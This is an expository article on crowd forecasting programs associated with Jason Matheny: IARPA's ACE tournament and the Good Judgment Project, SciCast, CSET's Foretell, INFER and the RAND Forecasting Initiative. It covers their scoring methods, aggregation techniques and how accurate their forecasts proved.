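# Jason Matheny and crowd forecasting at IARPA, CSET and RAND

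## The forecasting tournaments Matheny ran at IARPA

Jason Matheny is an American economist who heads RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization. Three of the institutions he has worked for, including RAND, took up crowd forecasting, which means asking many people separately for the probability of a future event and combining their answers into one number. The first and largest of these efforts was Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran from 2010 to 2015. IARPA funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. ACE was a forecasting tournament in which competing teams gave probabilities for the same events and IARPA scored them once it knew the outcomes. Matheny designed ACE and was its first manager. A university team, the Good Judgment Project, developed the winning methods.

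### Matheny's career

Matheny came to intelligence from public health. His RAND staff profile, *Jason Matheny* (2023), lists a bachelor's degree in art history from Chicago, an MBA from Duke, and a master's in public health and a doctorate in applied economics from Johns Hopkins. He worked at the World Bank, the Center for Biosecurity, Oxford, Princeton and the Applied Physics Laboratory, and co-founded two biotechnology companies, before joining IARPA as a program manager in 2009. Besides ACE, he managed Open Source Indicators, which looked for early signs of unrest and disease in public data, and ForeST, a tournament on technical milestones. He later led IARPA's Office for Anticipating Surprise. In August 2015, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that he would direct IARPA (ODNI, 2015).

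Matheny left IARPA in 2018 and became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He then directed policy on technology and security at the White House, with posts at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. RAND named him its sixth president, effective 5 July 2022 (RAND, 2022). He still held the post in July 2026, according to RAND's *Leadership* page.

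### Scoring a forecast, and why averaging helps

The case for forecasting tournaments starts from the vagueness of verbal forecasts. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, the psychologists who led the Good Judgment Project, and their colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that someone who warns that a thing "might happen" could mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Such a warning can hardly ever be wrong, whereas the error in a numerical forecast can be measured.

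IARPA used the Brier score, the usual measure of forecast accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Brier's original version adds the same term for the opposite outcome, which doubles these scores to 0.32 and 0.72. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) writes out the doubled formula for this same example but prints the undoubled totals. On yes-or-no questions, both versions give the same result for comparisons such as "60 percent better", because the factor of two cancels.

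Because the errors are squared, a forecaster does best by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is p but reports q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p.

Squaring also explains why crowds do well. Suppose an event happens, and three people had put it at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.187. The average of their forecasts is 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.160. The difference, 0.027, is the variance of the three forecasts. The error of the average forecast always equals the members' average error minus this variance. The average forecast therefore never does worse than the members do on average, and it beats them by more when they disagree more. It can do worse than the best member, here the person who said 0.8, but nobody knows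 beforehand who that will be.

Averaging cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. If the same misleading news report lowers all three people's forecasts by 0.1, their average also drops by 0.1 and its error rises to 0.25. Much of what the ACE teams tried was meant to improve on the simple average, either by finding out who deserved more weight or by correcting errors the whole crowd shared.

### How ACE worked

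In *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, a briefing for prospective bidders on 19 May 2010, Matheny (2010) described how the agencies made forecasts. Their forecasts were typically qualitative and came from single analysts or small groups, and they generally did not measure how much analysts disagreed. Research had meanwhile shown that mathematical combinations of many independent judgments were better than forecasts from single analysts or small groups. Two simple ways of combining judgments, the unweighted average and the prediction market, had proved hard to improve on. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. No study had yet used detailed data on large numbers of forecasters to find the best way to combine their judgments. Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some action is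 taken or some other event occurs, had also barely been evaluated. These are the "contingent estimates" of the program's name.

The formal call for proposals followed on 30 June. In IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), with Matheny as the agency's point of contact, the rules were these:

- The program manager would send every team the same questions, about 100 a year, on political, military, economic, scientific and social events from a month to more than a year away. One sample question was whether a given country would default on its debt in 2011.
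- Each team would recruit its own forecasters, in the hundreds or thousands, and could not motivate them with prize money.
- Teams would keep a combined forecast running on every open question, and IARPA would score it over the whole life of the question. An early correct forecast therefore earned more than a late one.
- The baseline was the unweighted average of a separate group of forecasters recruited by the government's own test team.
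- Teams had to beat that baseline by 20 percent in the first year, 35 in the second, 50 in the third and more than 50 in the fourth.

In May Matheny had planned five years and a target of 65 percent for the fourth, so IARPA scaled back its plans a little before the program started. The contract was still demanding. IARPA funded teams a year at a time and warned that it would not invite back any that offered "only minor enhancements to the current state of the art." It set the questions, the benchmark and the scoring, and let the teams decide almost everything else, including how to ask for forecasts, which forecasters to trust and how to combine their answers.

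IARPA's program page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, lists five prime contractors: Applied Research Associates, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions and the University of California, Berkeley. The Good Judgment Project worked under a contract with the Universities of Pennsylvania and California. Forecasting began in 2011. According to Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, IARPA ended the contest after the second year and kept only the Good Judgment Project. Comparisons with rival teams therefore rest on two seasons and a little over 200 questions.

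ODNI credits Matheny with having "conceptualized, developed, managed" the ACE program, though he did not manage it to the end. Steven Rieber was program manager by November 2014, when he spoke at the Belfer Center's *Intelligence Seminar* at Harvard. Matheny told Harbert in *IARPA’s New Director Wants You to Surprise Him* that ACE drew more than 20,000 people and over 2 million judgments in total.

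### How the Good Judgment Project won

The Good Judgment Project outperformed the other teams partly because it recruited and kept thousands of volunteers. Forecasting took about an hour a week, and the other four teams had trouble finding and keeping enough people, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study. The project's volunteers were not representative of the public, since 83 percent were men and 57 percent had postgraduate training, according to figures collected by Kokotajlo (2019) in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. They were paid a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that better recruitment and retention gave the project an advantage of roughly 10 percent over the other programs.

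The project also randomly assigned its volunteers to different experimental conditions, so its claims about training and teamwork are better founded than most in the field. Some volunteers took a training module of about an hour, which taught them to start with how often similar events had happened before looking at the particular case, to average whatever estimates they could find, and to watch for overconfidence. Trained forecasters were about 10 percent more accurate, and the benefit persisted in all four years. Some of the benefit may have come from effort, since Kokotajlo notes that trained forecasters also made more predictions per question, but the training seems to have had a direct effect as well.

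Other volunteers worked in teams, where they could share evidence and argue. The teams beat people working alone, again by about 10 percent, despite the statistical worry that discussion would destroy the independence that makes averaging work. Mellers and colleagues report that the result held four years in a row.

At the end of each year the project named the top 2 percent of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in elite teams of twelve. Skeptics the project consulted expected the superforecasters' luck to run out, but their performance mostly held up. In the second year the averaged forecasts of five such teams beat the target IARPA had set for the fourth year. According to Kokotajlo's summary, about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which suggests a good deal of skill and some luck. In this case, though, the project did not use random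 assignment, and superforecasters had talent, a flattering title and talented colleagues all at once. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they could not say how the same people would have done without the title, or how ordinary forecasters would have done with it.

(There is an irony in this. IARPA had cautioned bidders against methods whose success depended critically on the people recruited, because intelligence analysts would be a different and less predictable crowd. Recruiting well and skimming off the best was a large part of how the Good Judgment Project won.)

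The biggest single gain, about 35 percent over unweighted averaging, came from arithmetic. The project's algorithm discounted old forecasts and gave more weight to people with a record of accuracy or effort. Then it pushed the result away from 50 percent, a step known as extremizing. Mellers and colleagues describe the rule in terms of odds. Turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p); take the geometric mean across forecasters; raise it to an exponent a, estimated from past questions; and turn the result back into a probability. A combined forecast of p becomes

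pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With an illustrative exponent of 2.5, a forecast of 0.70 becomes about 0.89, while a forecast of 0.50 does not change. An exponent below 1 would move the forecast toward 0.50.

Extremizing can help when forecasters hold different evidence. Suppose ten people each have a different piece of evidence that an event is coming, and each forecasts 0.70, holding back because of what she doesn't know. Someone who had all ten pieces would give a much higher probability, but the average of the ten forecasts is still 0.70. If all ten have only read the same article, extremizing makes the crowd overconfident. Moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.89 improves the Brier score only if events that the crowd rates at 0.70 happen more than about 80 percent of the time, the midpoint between the two numbers.

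Two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, later wrote in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that aggregation algorithms had not generally made superforecasters significantly more accurate. Good Judgment reports that the superforecasters' forecasts, without any sophisticated aggregation, were virtually indistinguishable from those of its best algorithm, which also used forecasts from 1,200 other people. One plausible reason is that superforecasters had already shared their evidence in discussion and adjusted their forecasts. If so, the 35 percent gain applies to large crowds of ordinary volunteers, and an agency that applied the same exponent to a small panel of its best people could easily make their combined forecast less accurate.

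### How large the gain was

ODNI said in 2015 that ACE had increased the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts "by more than 50%." Other sources give different numbers, mostly because they use different baselines.

| Reduction in Brier score | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Simple average of the project's own volunteers who worked alone and untrained | Tetlock and colleagues |
| 60% in year 1, 78% in year 2 | Official control group | Kokotajlo, quoting earlier accounts |
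| About 70% | Benchmark group's unweighted average | *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* |
| 40% | The other research teams | Tetlock and colleagues |
| 35% to 72% | Each other team, against the superforecasters' median | Good Judgment |

"More than 50%" is best read as a minimum. It was the program's target for its final year, and every published comparison with a simple average exceeds it. The baseline was always a simple average of recruited forecasters' predictions, so the figures do not show that the intelligence agencies' own forecasts became 50 percent more accurate, as a casual reader might conclude from ODNI's loose wording.

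A 60 percent improvement means a score 60 percent lower, not being right 60 percent more often. In the second year, the best individual superforecaster scored 0.14 on the doubled scale, which Kokotajlo gives as more than 60 percent better than the control group. The control group therefore scored above 0.35. Someone who always said 77 percent and was right 77 percent of the time would score about 0.35, while someone who always said 92 percent and was right that often would score about 0.15. The improvement is roughly the difference between those two people, which is large. By a cruder measure, the project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of all daily forecasts.

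IARPA chose questions on which a reasonable forecast lay between about 10 and 90 percent, and nearly all were due to resolve within a year. The results are strong evidence of how well crowds forecast questions like these, but much weaker evidence of how well they forecast events a decade away or rare catastrophes, where a crowd could go years without being scored.

### Volunteers against intelligence analysts

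The best-known claim about the project is that its amateurs beat professionals who had access to classified information. It became public in November 2013, when David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters had "performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts." Mellers and colleagues repeated the figure in 2019, attributing it to "intelligent lay people" using the Good Judgment Project's methods.

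The later versions are based on a 2015 manuscript by Seth Goldstein and three colleagues. Goldstein had been a technical adviser to ACE and later helped manage the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, according to a biography published by Government Executive (2019). The market was an internal government system, started in 2010, on which analysts with clearances traded on future events. Goldstein's team took 139 questions that ran on both the market and the Good Judgment Project between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market 0.23 (lower is better), an advantage of 34.7 percent for the project's volunteers.

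That much is solid, but both the people and the way of combining their forecasts differed. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by a research consultancy (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), used other results from the same manuscript to separate the two effects. The Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, while the plain average of its volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. On this evidence, most of the 34.7 percent probably came from the algorithm used to combine the forecasts, and applying it to the analysts' forecasts might have closed much of the gap. The reviewers knew of no test of that. Goldstein's team had also picked the winning method after seeing the results, but several of the project's other methods came within 2 percent of it, so luck in the choice explains little of the difference.

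The claim is false as a statement about superforecasters, because the winning method drew on a mixed pool, mostly regular volunteers. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that no data compare superforecasters directly with analysts, and that their company's website had added to the confusion. The closest indirect evidence comes from the following year, when a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as the mixed-pool algorithm. Fewer than 20 percent of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so his 30 percent figure must have rested largely on something else.

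It is also doubtful that the analysts' market measured expertise. Participants chose their own questions, and Christian Ruhl, replying to technicalities and colleagues, pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the ruble. The volunteers received gift cards. Classified markets have few traders, so their prices are slow to change.

Still, the tie between the two markets is striking. Volunteers working from newspapers and search engines roughly matched analysts who could read intercepts and used the same kind of tool. This suggests that access to secret information gave the analysts no decisive edge on questions of this kind. The information may still have been valuable, since the volunteers may have compensated for lacking it with greater effort or skill.

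Analysts normally write reports, mostly in words, rather than trade in a market. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tried to score such reports by having analysts read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. On average, reading the reports did not make the readers' own forecasts more accurate. David Mandel objected that the readers whose own forecasts were accurate also scored well on their readings of the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of Brier scores. The scores may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy more than the reports' accuracy.

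Researchers used the Good Judgment Project's data to test how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded to the intelligence agencies' official scale, which sorts probabilities into seven verbal categories, from "remote" to "almost certainly." Rounding made the superforecasters' average Brier score 6.1 percent worse, compared with only 0.5 percent for untrained people working alone.

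## Forecasting technology: from IARPA's ForeST to CSET's Foretell

ACE dealt mainly with geopolitics. Matheny also managed Forecasting Science and Technology (ForeST), a tournament on technical milestones that began in June 2013. One question was how fast the world's top supercomputer would be at the end of that year. Matheny told Harbert in 2015 that about 15,000 people had forecast around 1,000 milestones over two years. He said they had significantly outperformed both statistical forecasts of technology trends and small groups of experts, but the research team's own figures support a weaker claim.

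George Mason University ran the program's public tournament, SciCast, with Charles Twardy in charge. IARPA's *ForeST* also lists BAE Systems and SRI International as prime contractors. George Mason had competed in ACE with a prediction market on world events. Robin Hanson, an economist on the team, wrote in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Announcing* that SciCast was replacing that market and could support ten times as many users and questions.

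### How SciCast worked

SciCast was a prediction market in which people mainly played for points. Software called a market maker took the other side of any bet a forecaster had enough points to cover, so she didn't need to find another person to bet against. She saw the current probability and typed in her own. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) give the payoff rule in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*. If she moves the probability of an outcome from p to x and that outcome occurs, her points change by b × ln(x/p), where b is a constant that sets how many points are at stake in a given move.

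One early question was whether Amazon would deliver packages by drone by the end of 2017. The market put the chance slightly above 50 percent, according to George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014). Suppose b is 100 and a forecaster moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.60. She gains about 18 points if the deliveries happen and loses about 22 if they don't. If she believes the probability is 0.60, she should expect to gain about 2 points. If she moved the market to 0.90 instead, she would gain about 59 points or lose about 161, and with the same belief she should expect to lose about 29. As with the Brier score, she does best on average by reporting what she believes.

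People who are often right collect points and can move the market further than people who are often wrong and run short of points. This gives good forecasters more weight, which the Good Judgment Project did with an algorithm. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* presents this weighting as the reason markets beat averages. In ACE, though, the algorithm outperformed the markets.

SciCast's main novelty was that forecasters could link questions. George Mason's example was a link between honeybee deaths and the cherry harvest. Suppose the market puts the chance of heavy bee losses at 30 percent, and the chance of a poor harvest at 70 percent if losses are heavy and 20 percent if they are not. The overall chance of a poor harvest is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 35 percent. If forecasters respond to bad news about bees by raising the chance of heavy losses to 60 percent, the software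 automatically raises the chance of a poor harvest to 50 percent. A forecaster could also bet on the link alone. If she raised the 70 percent figure, she would win or lose only if heavy bee losses occurred, and her trade would not change the probability of those losses. SciCast could therefore collect the conditional forecasts that Matheny had described in 2010 as barely evaluated.

The difficulty is that even thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible sets of answers, and SciCast had hundreds of questions. The team's software stored only the direct links between questions, in a structure called a Bayesian network, and calculated the rest as needed. Users could add links, but had to place larger bets on links that required more computing.

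### How well SciCast did

Matheny's figures for the size of the tournament are roughly right. Twardy (2018), in *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets*, counts 10,000 participants, 1,200 variables and 130,000 forecasts over 540 days. Only 619 questions had reached an outcome. Participants made only about 13 forecasts each on average, compared with about 100 in ACE, according to Matheny's figures.

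Twardy gives SciCast an average error of 0.3, where zero is perfect and a coin toss scores 0.5. Someone who always said 82 percent and was right 82 percent of the time would score about the same. But beating a coin toss takes little skill. Technical milestones often miss their deadlines, and if four in five did, someone who knew nothing about technology could say 20 percent every time and score 0.32.

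Money seems to have helped. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that small payments for activity produced large spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. From November 2014 to March 2015, the team offered $2,250 in Amazon credit to each of the 15 best forecasters and $225 to each of the next 135. Twardy puts the average error with prizes at 0.1, about the score of someone who always said 95 percent and was right 95 percent of the time. The comparison may overstate how much the prizes improved accuracy, since people competing for money had a reason to seek out questions whose answers were nearly settled.

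IARPA's summary says that independent testing found SciCast "exceeds current accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%" but doesn't name the benchmarks. George Mason had given the same number at the launch in January 2014, for a two-year test that compared its method with a simple average on geopolitical questions. None of these accounts gives a score for a statistical projection or a panel of experts, the two alternatives Matheny named. He may well have seen such scores, since IARPA planned to test SciCast against other forecasting methods, but his statement is the only support for the claim in these accounts.

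### CSET and the launch of Foretell

Matheny's next institution, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), began with a grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The funder's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records an award of $55 million over five years in January 2019, filed under potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy wanted a think tank that would give nonpartisan technical advice on emerging technologies and their security implications. Georgetown announced CSET on 28 February. Matheny explained in the Washington Post story *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* that there was "huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply." Open Philanthropy later added $8 million.

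CSET opened Foretell, its crowd forecasting platform, on 8 June 2020. Michael Page, a research fellow who had been a litigator and then a policy adviser at OpenAI, was the first author of the paper that set out its method. The company Cultivate Labs maintained the website and helped recruit forecasters. By October, Foretell had about 1,000 forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields.

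There is little evidence that Matheny worked on Foretell himself. He directed CSET at the time, so he presumably approved the project. But he did not co-write the paper *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), and he is not among the fourteen people thanked in it for their input. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), an interview that covered both forecasting and CSET, he talked at length about IARPA's tournaments but never mentioned Foretell.

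The idea behind the platform came from Philip Tetlock, who is thanked in the paper. A forecasting tournament needs questions with clear answers and fairly short deadlines, but policymakers often want to know something larger, such as whether the United States and China are heading for a cold war. In a paper he prepared for IARPA in August 2017, when Matheny was its director, Tetlock proposed asking clusters of short-term questions whose answers would together make one side of such a debate more plausible. Foretell used a simplified version of this method.

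### From scenarios to trend departures

Page and colleagues began with two uncertainties about 2025: whether tensions between the United States and China would rise or fall, and whether the AI industry would boom or decline. They left out the combination of falling tensions and a declining industry, which they judged unlikely after consulting experts, and wrote scenarios for the other three:

- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** tensions rise while AI booms. Economic and security goals keep colliding, and deep divisions open between the Defense Department and the AI industry.
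- **Virtually Integrated:** tensions ease, AI flourishes and companies employ remote workers around the world.
- **Domestic & Securitized:** tensions rise, the economy weakens and the AI industry leans more on defense funding.

They then listed trends that would be early signs of each scenario, and chose quantities to measure each trend over the next three to 18 months. For tensions, they used trade volume, the share of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) that went to Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

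Each quantity got two forecasts. One was a statistical projection from past values by exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent values the most weight. It came with a 95 percent confidence interval, the range in which the result should fall 19 times out of 20. The other was the crowd's forecast, which people made after seeing the same past values. The trend departure is the gap between the two:

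(crowd forecast − projection) / width of the confidence interval.

Dividing by the width puts all the quantities on one scale. A small gap is more surprising in a number that rarely changes than in one that changes a lot every year.

CSET published the full calculation for US–China trade in 2020. The projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide, and the crowd forecast $510 billion. The forecast trend departure was (510 − 635)/151, or −0.8. Actual trade came to $560 billion, a departure of −0.5. The crowd had expected too steep a fall, but its error of 0.3 was smaller than the projection's 0.5. Because the formula divides by the full width of the interval, a departure of 0.5 in either direction is at about the edge of the interval.

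The last step was to combine the departures. For 2021 the four measures of tension had departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, with the signs set so that a positive number meant more tension. Their average was 0.6. The results that Page and colleagues published in October 2020 look like this, with a dash where a trend had no bearing on a scenario:

| Trend | Trend departure | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Virtually Integrated | Domestic & Securitized |
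|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | +0.6 | for | against | for |
| Defense Department AI spending | +0.2 | for | against | for |
| Commercial AI investment | +0.2 | for | for | against |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | – | against | for |
| Remote tech work | +5.2 | – | for | against |

Page and colleagues read this as a close contest between the two scenarios with rising tensions, with commercial investment slightly favoring Tense Economic-Security Balance. Subtracting the total departures against each scenario from the total in its favor would instead put Virtually Integrated well ahead, with 4.3 to 1.0 for Tense Economic-Security Balance. Remote work accounts for all of that lead, and it was a single measure in the first year of a pandemic. Page and colleagues refused to compute such totals because, with so few measures, doing so would only magnify the errors. That was sensible, but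 it left the question policymakers cared about to the analysts' judgment.

They also argued that technical choices should hardly matter because they were looking only for big changes. Their own trade figures give some reason to doubt this. In 2019, trade fell $109 billion short of the projection, a departure of 1.5. The crowd expected a larger shortfall for 2021, $142 billion, but that departure was only 0.9 because the unusual 2019 result had more than doubled the width of the interval.

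### How accurate the crowd was

CSET tested the method on the first 16 of these questions to resolve. The crowd's average error was 0.28, compared with 0.54 for the projections. The crowd was closer on nine questions and the projection on two, and CSET counted the other five as ties. Two of the crowd's misses were on facial recognition questions, where it expected funding and media controversy to stay on trend, but both fell.

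CSET warned that the sample was small and the forecast periods varied in length. Some questions also stayed open during the period they asked about, so forecasters could have seen part of the answer. CSET went back to earlier forecasts where this risk seemed greatest and found no material difference.

The timing of the test is a bigger problem. Five of the 16 results fell outside the projections' 95 percent intervals, when fewer than one would be expected to. The pandemic had disrupted many trends, and the forecasters knew about it, while the projections used only past values. The jump in remote software jobs accounts for about a third of the crowd's advantage. Without that question the crowd would still have led, by 0.28 to 0.47. But a crowd that reads the news should beat a trend line in a year like 2020, so the test is weak evidence of how the crowd would do in ordinary years.

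For trade in 2021, however, the crowd was wrong. It forecast $505 billion, against a trend projection of $647 billion, and the actual total was a little over $650 billion, according to the Census Bureau. The crowd's large departure from the trend was therefore a false alarm. Trade then rose to a record in 2022 while political relations got worse, which suggests that trade was a poor measure of tension.

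Picking out good forecasters did not work reliably either. According to technicalities and colleagues, a team including one of them, Misha Yagudin, finished Foretell's tournament with a relative Brier score four times better than that of the official "top forecaster" team.

### Experts on the Pentagon and Silicon Valley

The relationship between the Defense Department and the technology industry was one thing that could separate the two leading scenarios. CSET examined it in a case study, which Page (2022) announced in *Just Released CSET Paper* on 1 January 2022. The researchers broke the future of the relationship into measurable parts and used the crowd's forecasts to arbitrate disagreements among a group of experts. CSET said the approach could also show what was driving the experts' views.

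A crowd forecast can settle only some disagreements between experts. If two experts agree that defense contracts with large technology companies are a good sign of the relationship but disagree about whether the contracts will grow, a forecast can help, and the contract data will eventually show who was right. If one thinks contracts matter most and the other thinks protests by engineers do, no forecast can decide between them. Experts would also need a reason to defer to this crowd. The 16-question test had compared it with trend lines. Page and colleagues had planned to compare it with subject-matter experts during the pilot, which would have been a better test of whether it should arbitrate between experts.

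### The scenarios and the real 2025

Of the three scenarios, Tense Economic-Security Balance came closest to what happened. In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent before agreeing to a truce in May, and they fought for much of the year over exports of advanced chips and rare earths. The AI industry boomed on private investment, so it didn't need the defense money that sustains it in Domestic & Securitized. The forecast of deep divisions with the Defense Department was less accurate. In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

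The crowd deserves only modest credit for this. Two of the three scenarios had tensions rising, as they already were when Foretell opened. CSET gave the scenarios no probabilities and set no rules for deciding which had come true, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. It is unclear whether anyone has tried to score them formally another way.

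## How the platform passed from Georgetown to Maryland to RAND, and its end

Foretell spent about a year and a half at Georgetown. On 31 January 2022 Adam Russell told its more than 2,000 forecasters that it had joined a larger program at the University of Maryland called Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk (INFER). Russell was chief scientist of the university's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a research center that the US government funds. RAND took INFER over in February 2024, relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and closed it in 2026. Matheny headed CSET when the platform opened and RAND when it closed, but he held neither job when it moved to Maryland.

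| Date | Name and host | Funder | Operator | Matheny's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Foretell, at CSET | CSET, largely with Open Philanthropy's money | CSET and Cultivate Labs | Director of CSET, then the White House from 2021 |
| January 2022 | INFER, at ARLIS | Open Philanthropy | ARLIS and Cultivate Labs | White House, then president of RAND from July 2022 |
| February 2024 | INFER, at RAND | Not announced | RAND and Cultivate Labs | President of RAND |
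| September 2024 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | Not announced | RAND and Cultivate Labs | President of RAND |
| Between March and August 2026 | Closed | – | – | President of RAND |

Open Philanthropy gave ARLIS $7,993,780 over two years to develop two forecasting platforms for policymakers. Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security* dates the award to September 2021. Two years from INFER's launch would have ended in January 2024, so the money had probably almost run out when RAND took over. In its notice of the takeover, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) credited Open Philanthropy with INFER's seed funding but named no funder for the next stage.

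### Government clients and smaller questions

CSET's researchers had written the questions for their own studies at Georgetown. Russell (2022) explained in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that after the move to Maryland, US government policymakers would define the questions, and the answers would inform policy guidance and spending decisions. The first topics were AI, advanced computing, biotechnology and climate change. INFER listed the intelligence agencies and the Defense and State Departments among the organizations it supported.

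Russell described the public website as one of several forecasting sites the program would operate. Progress on the others seems to have been slow, because RAND's takeover notice describes a public site and mentions classified ones as a future goal.

INFER used issue decomposition to turn its clients' concerns into questions. Someone starts with a broad strategic issue, lists the drivers that would push it one way or another, splits those into narrower sub-drivers if necessary, and then looks for signals, meaning events or quantities that show where a driver is heading. Each signal becomes a question with a definite answer. The method predates RAND's involvement, although RAND later presented it as its own way of working. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022), Cultivate Labs developed it from techniques that intelligence analysts already used, and Foretell's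 scenario work contributed to it.

One example of a signal is a December 2020 question preserved in the archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Foretell asked its forecasters what share of the 2021 sales of the five largest makers of chip-making machines would come from China. The underlying issue was the future of the semiconductor industry. China depended on American, Japanese and Dutch machines to make advanced chips, and the US government was considering tighter limits on selling them. Four related questions covered trade in chips and in the machines. By the time the question closed in April 2021, 63 people had made 84 forecasts, and the crowd gave a 44 percent chance to the correct range, 25 to 30 percent, which was more than it gave to any of the other four ranges.

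CSET combined its forecasts using a common measure, the gap between each crowd forecast and a statistical projection. The later method has no fixed formula. Managers, data analysts and subject experts judge how the forecasts bear on the issue, and the result may be a report, a dashboard or an index. INFER's November 2023 report on Iran's nuclear program used a heatmap to show the direction of each signal. A client could therefore check each forecast against events but would have no way to score the conclusion drawn from them.

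INFER's *Looking back* (2023) describes workshops on Iran and on semiconductor supply chains, with experts from inside and outside government. INFER also posted some of the same questions as Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting program, to compare the two crowds. INFER reported 30 percent more forecasts than in 2022 and 36 percent more per forecaster, which implies that the number of forecasters fell by about 4 percent.

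### Paid forecasters and the relative Brier score

INFER relied increasingly on a small group of paid forecasters. These Pro Forecasters had good records and received a monthly stipend to keep forecasting on the clients' priorities. There were 85 of them, from 26 countries, in 2023, and RAND had 50 in 2024.

The platform ranked forecasters by relative Brier score, which measures a forecaster's accuracy against the crowd's. An ordinary Brier score, where zero is perfect, rewards people for choosing easy questions, since anyone who forecasts only near-certainties will score close to zero. A relative score removes that advantage because everyone else who answers those questions will also score close to zero.

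On the chip question, for example, the crowd's final forecast scores 0.43 under Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors on all the possible answers. A forecaster who gave 60 percent to the correct range and 10 percent to each of the others would score 0.20. Her score relative to the crowd would be 0.20 − 0.43, or −0.23, where a negative number means she did better. Someone who gave every range 20 percent would score 0.80, or +0.37 relative to the crowd. The site's own calculation was more involved because it scored people day by day. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only the last forecast a person made each day counted, and people who quit a question received no scores for the days after they left.

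When forecasters have answered only a few questions, their ranking mostly reflects luck. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard in autumn 2024, eleven of the top fifteen people had forecast on only one question. The leader had a score of −0.93 over 21 questions, while the person in third place had a score of −0.76 from one.

The Pro Forecasters' results are better evidence of skill, since RAND chose them for their earlier records and they then beat the crowd throughout the 2024 season (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, 2024). Some of their lead may have come from the stipend, which paid them to update more often. But a score relative to the crowd can't show whether the crowd forecast well, or whether RAND's clients would have done better to ask a few specialists.

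RAND did set up one such comparison. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow, was studying whether China could learn to make its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and her team compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. A RAND report, *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, assesses crowd forecasting alongside the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds.

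In its September 2024 guidance, RAND said the crowd forecast would start as the plain average of everyone's forecasts and would later give more weight to people with the best records. Such weighting had been part of the algorithm that brought the Good Judgment Project its largest gain in ACE.

### What RAND did with it

Under RAND, questions came from RAND researchers and the officials they advised, and RAND staff joined the outside volunteers as forecasters. RAND also hired six Pro Forecasters to coach its analysts. In 2024 the platform collected 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions, including forecasts made in January, before RAND took over.

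The projects that year included work on Russian propaganda before the German elections and on security in Africa. An unnamed government client asked about several trouble spots, including Syria and the South China Sea. RAND described these forecasts as inputs to research and did not cite any decision they had changed.

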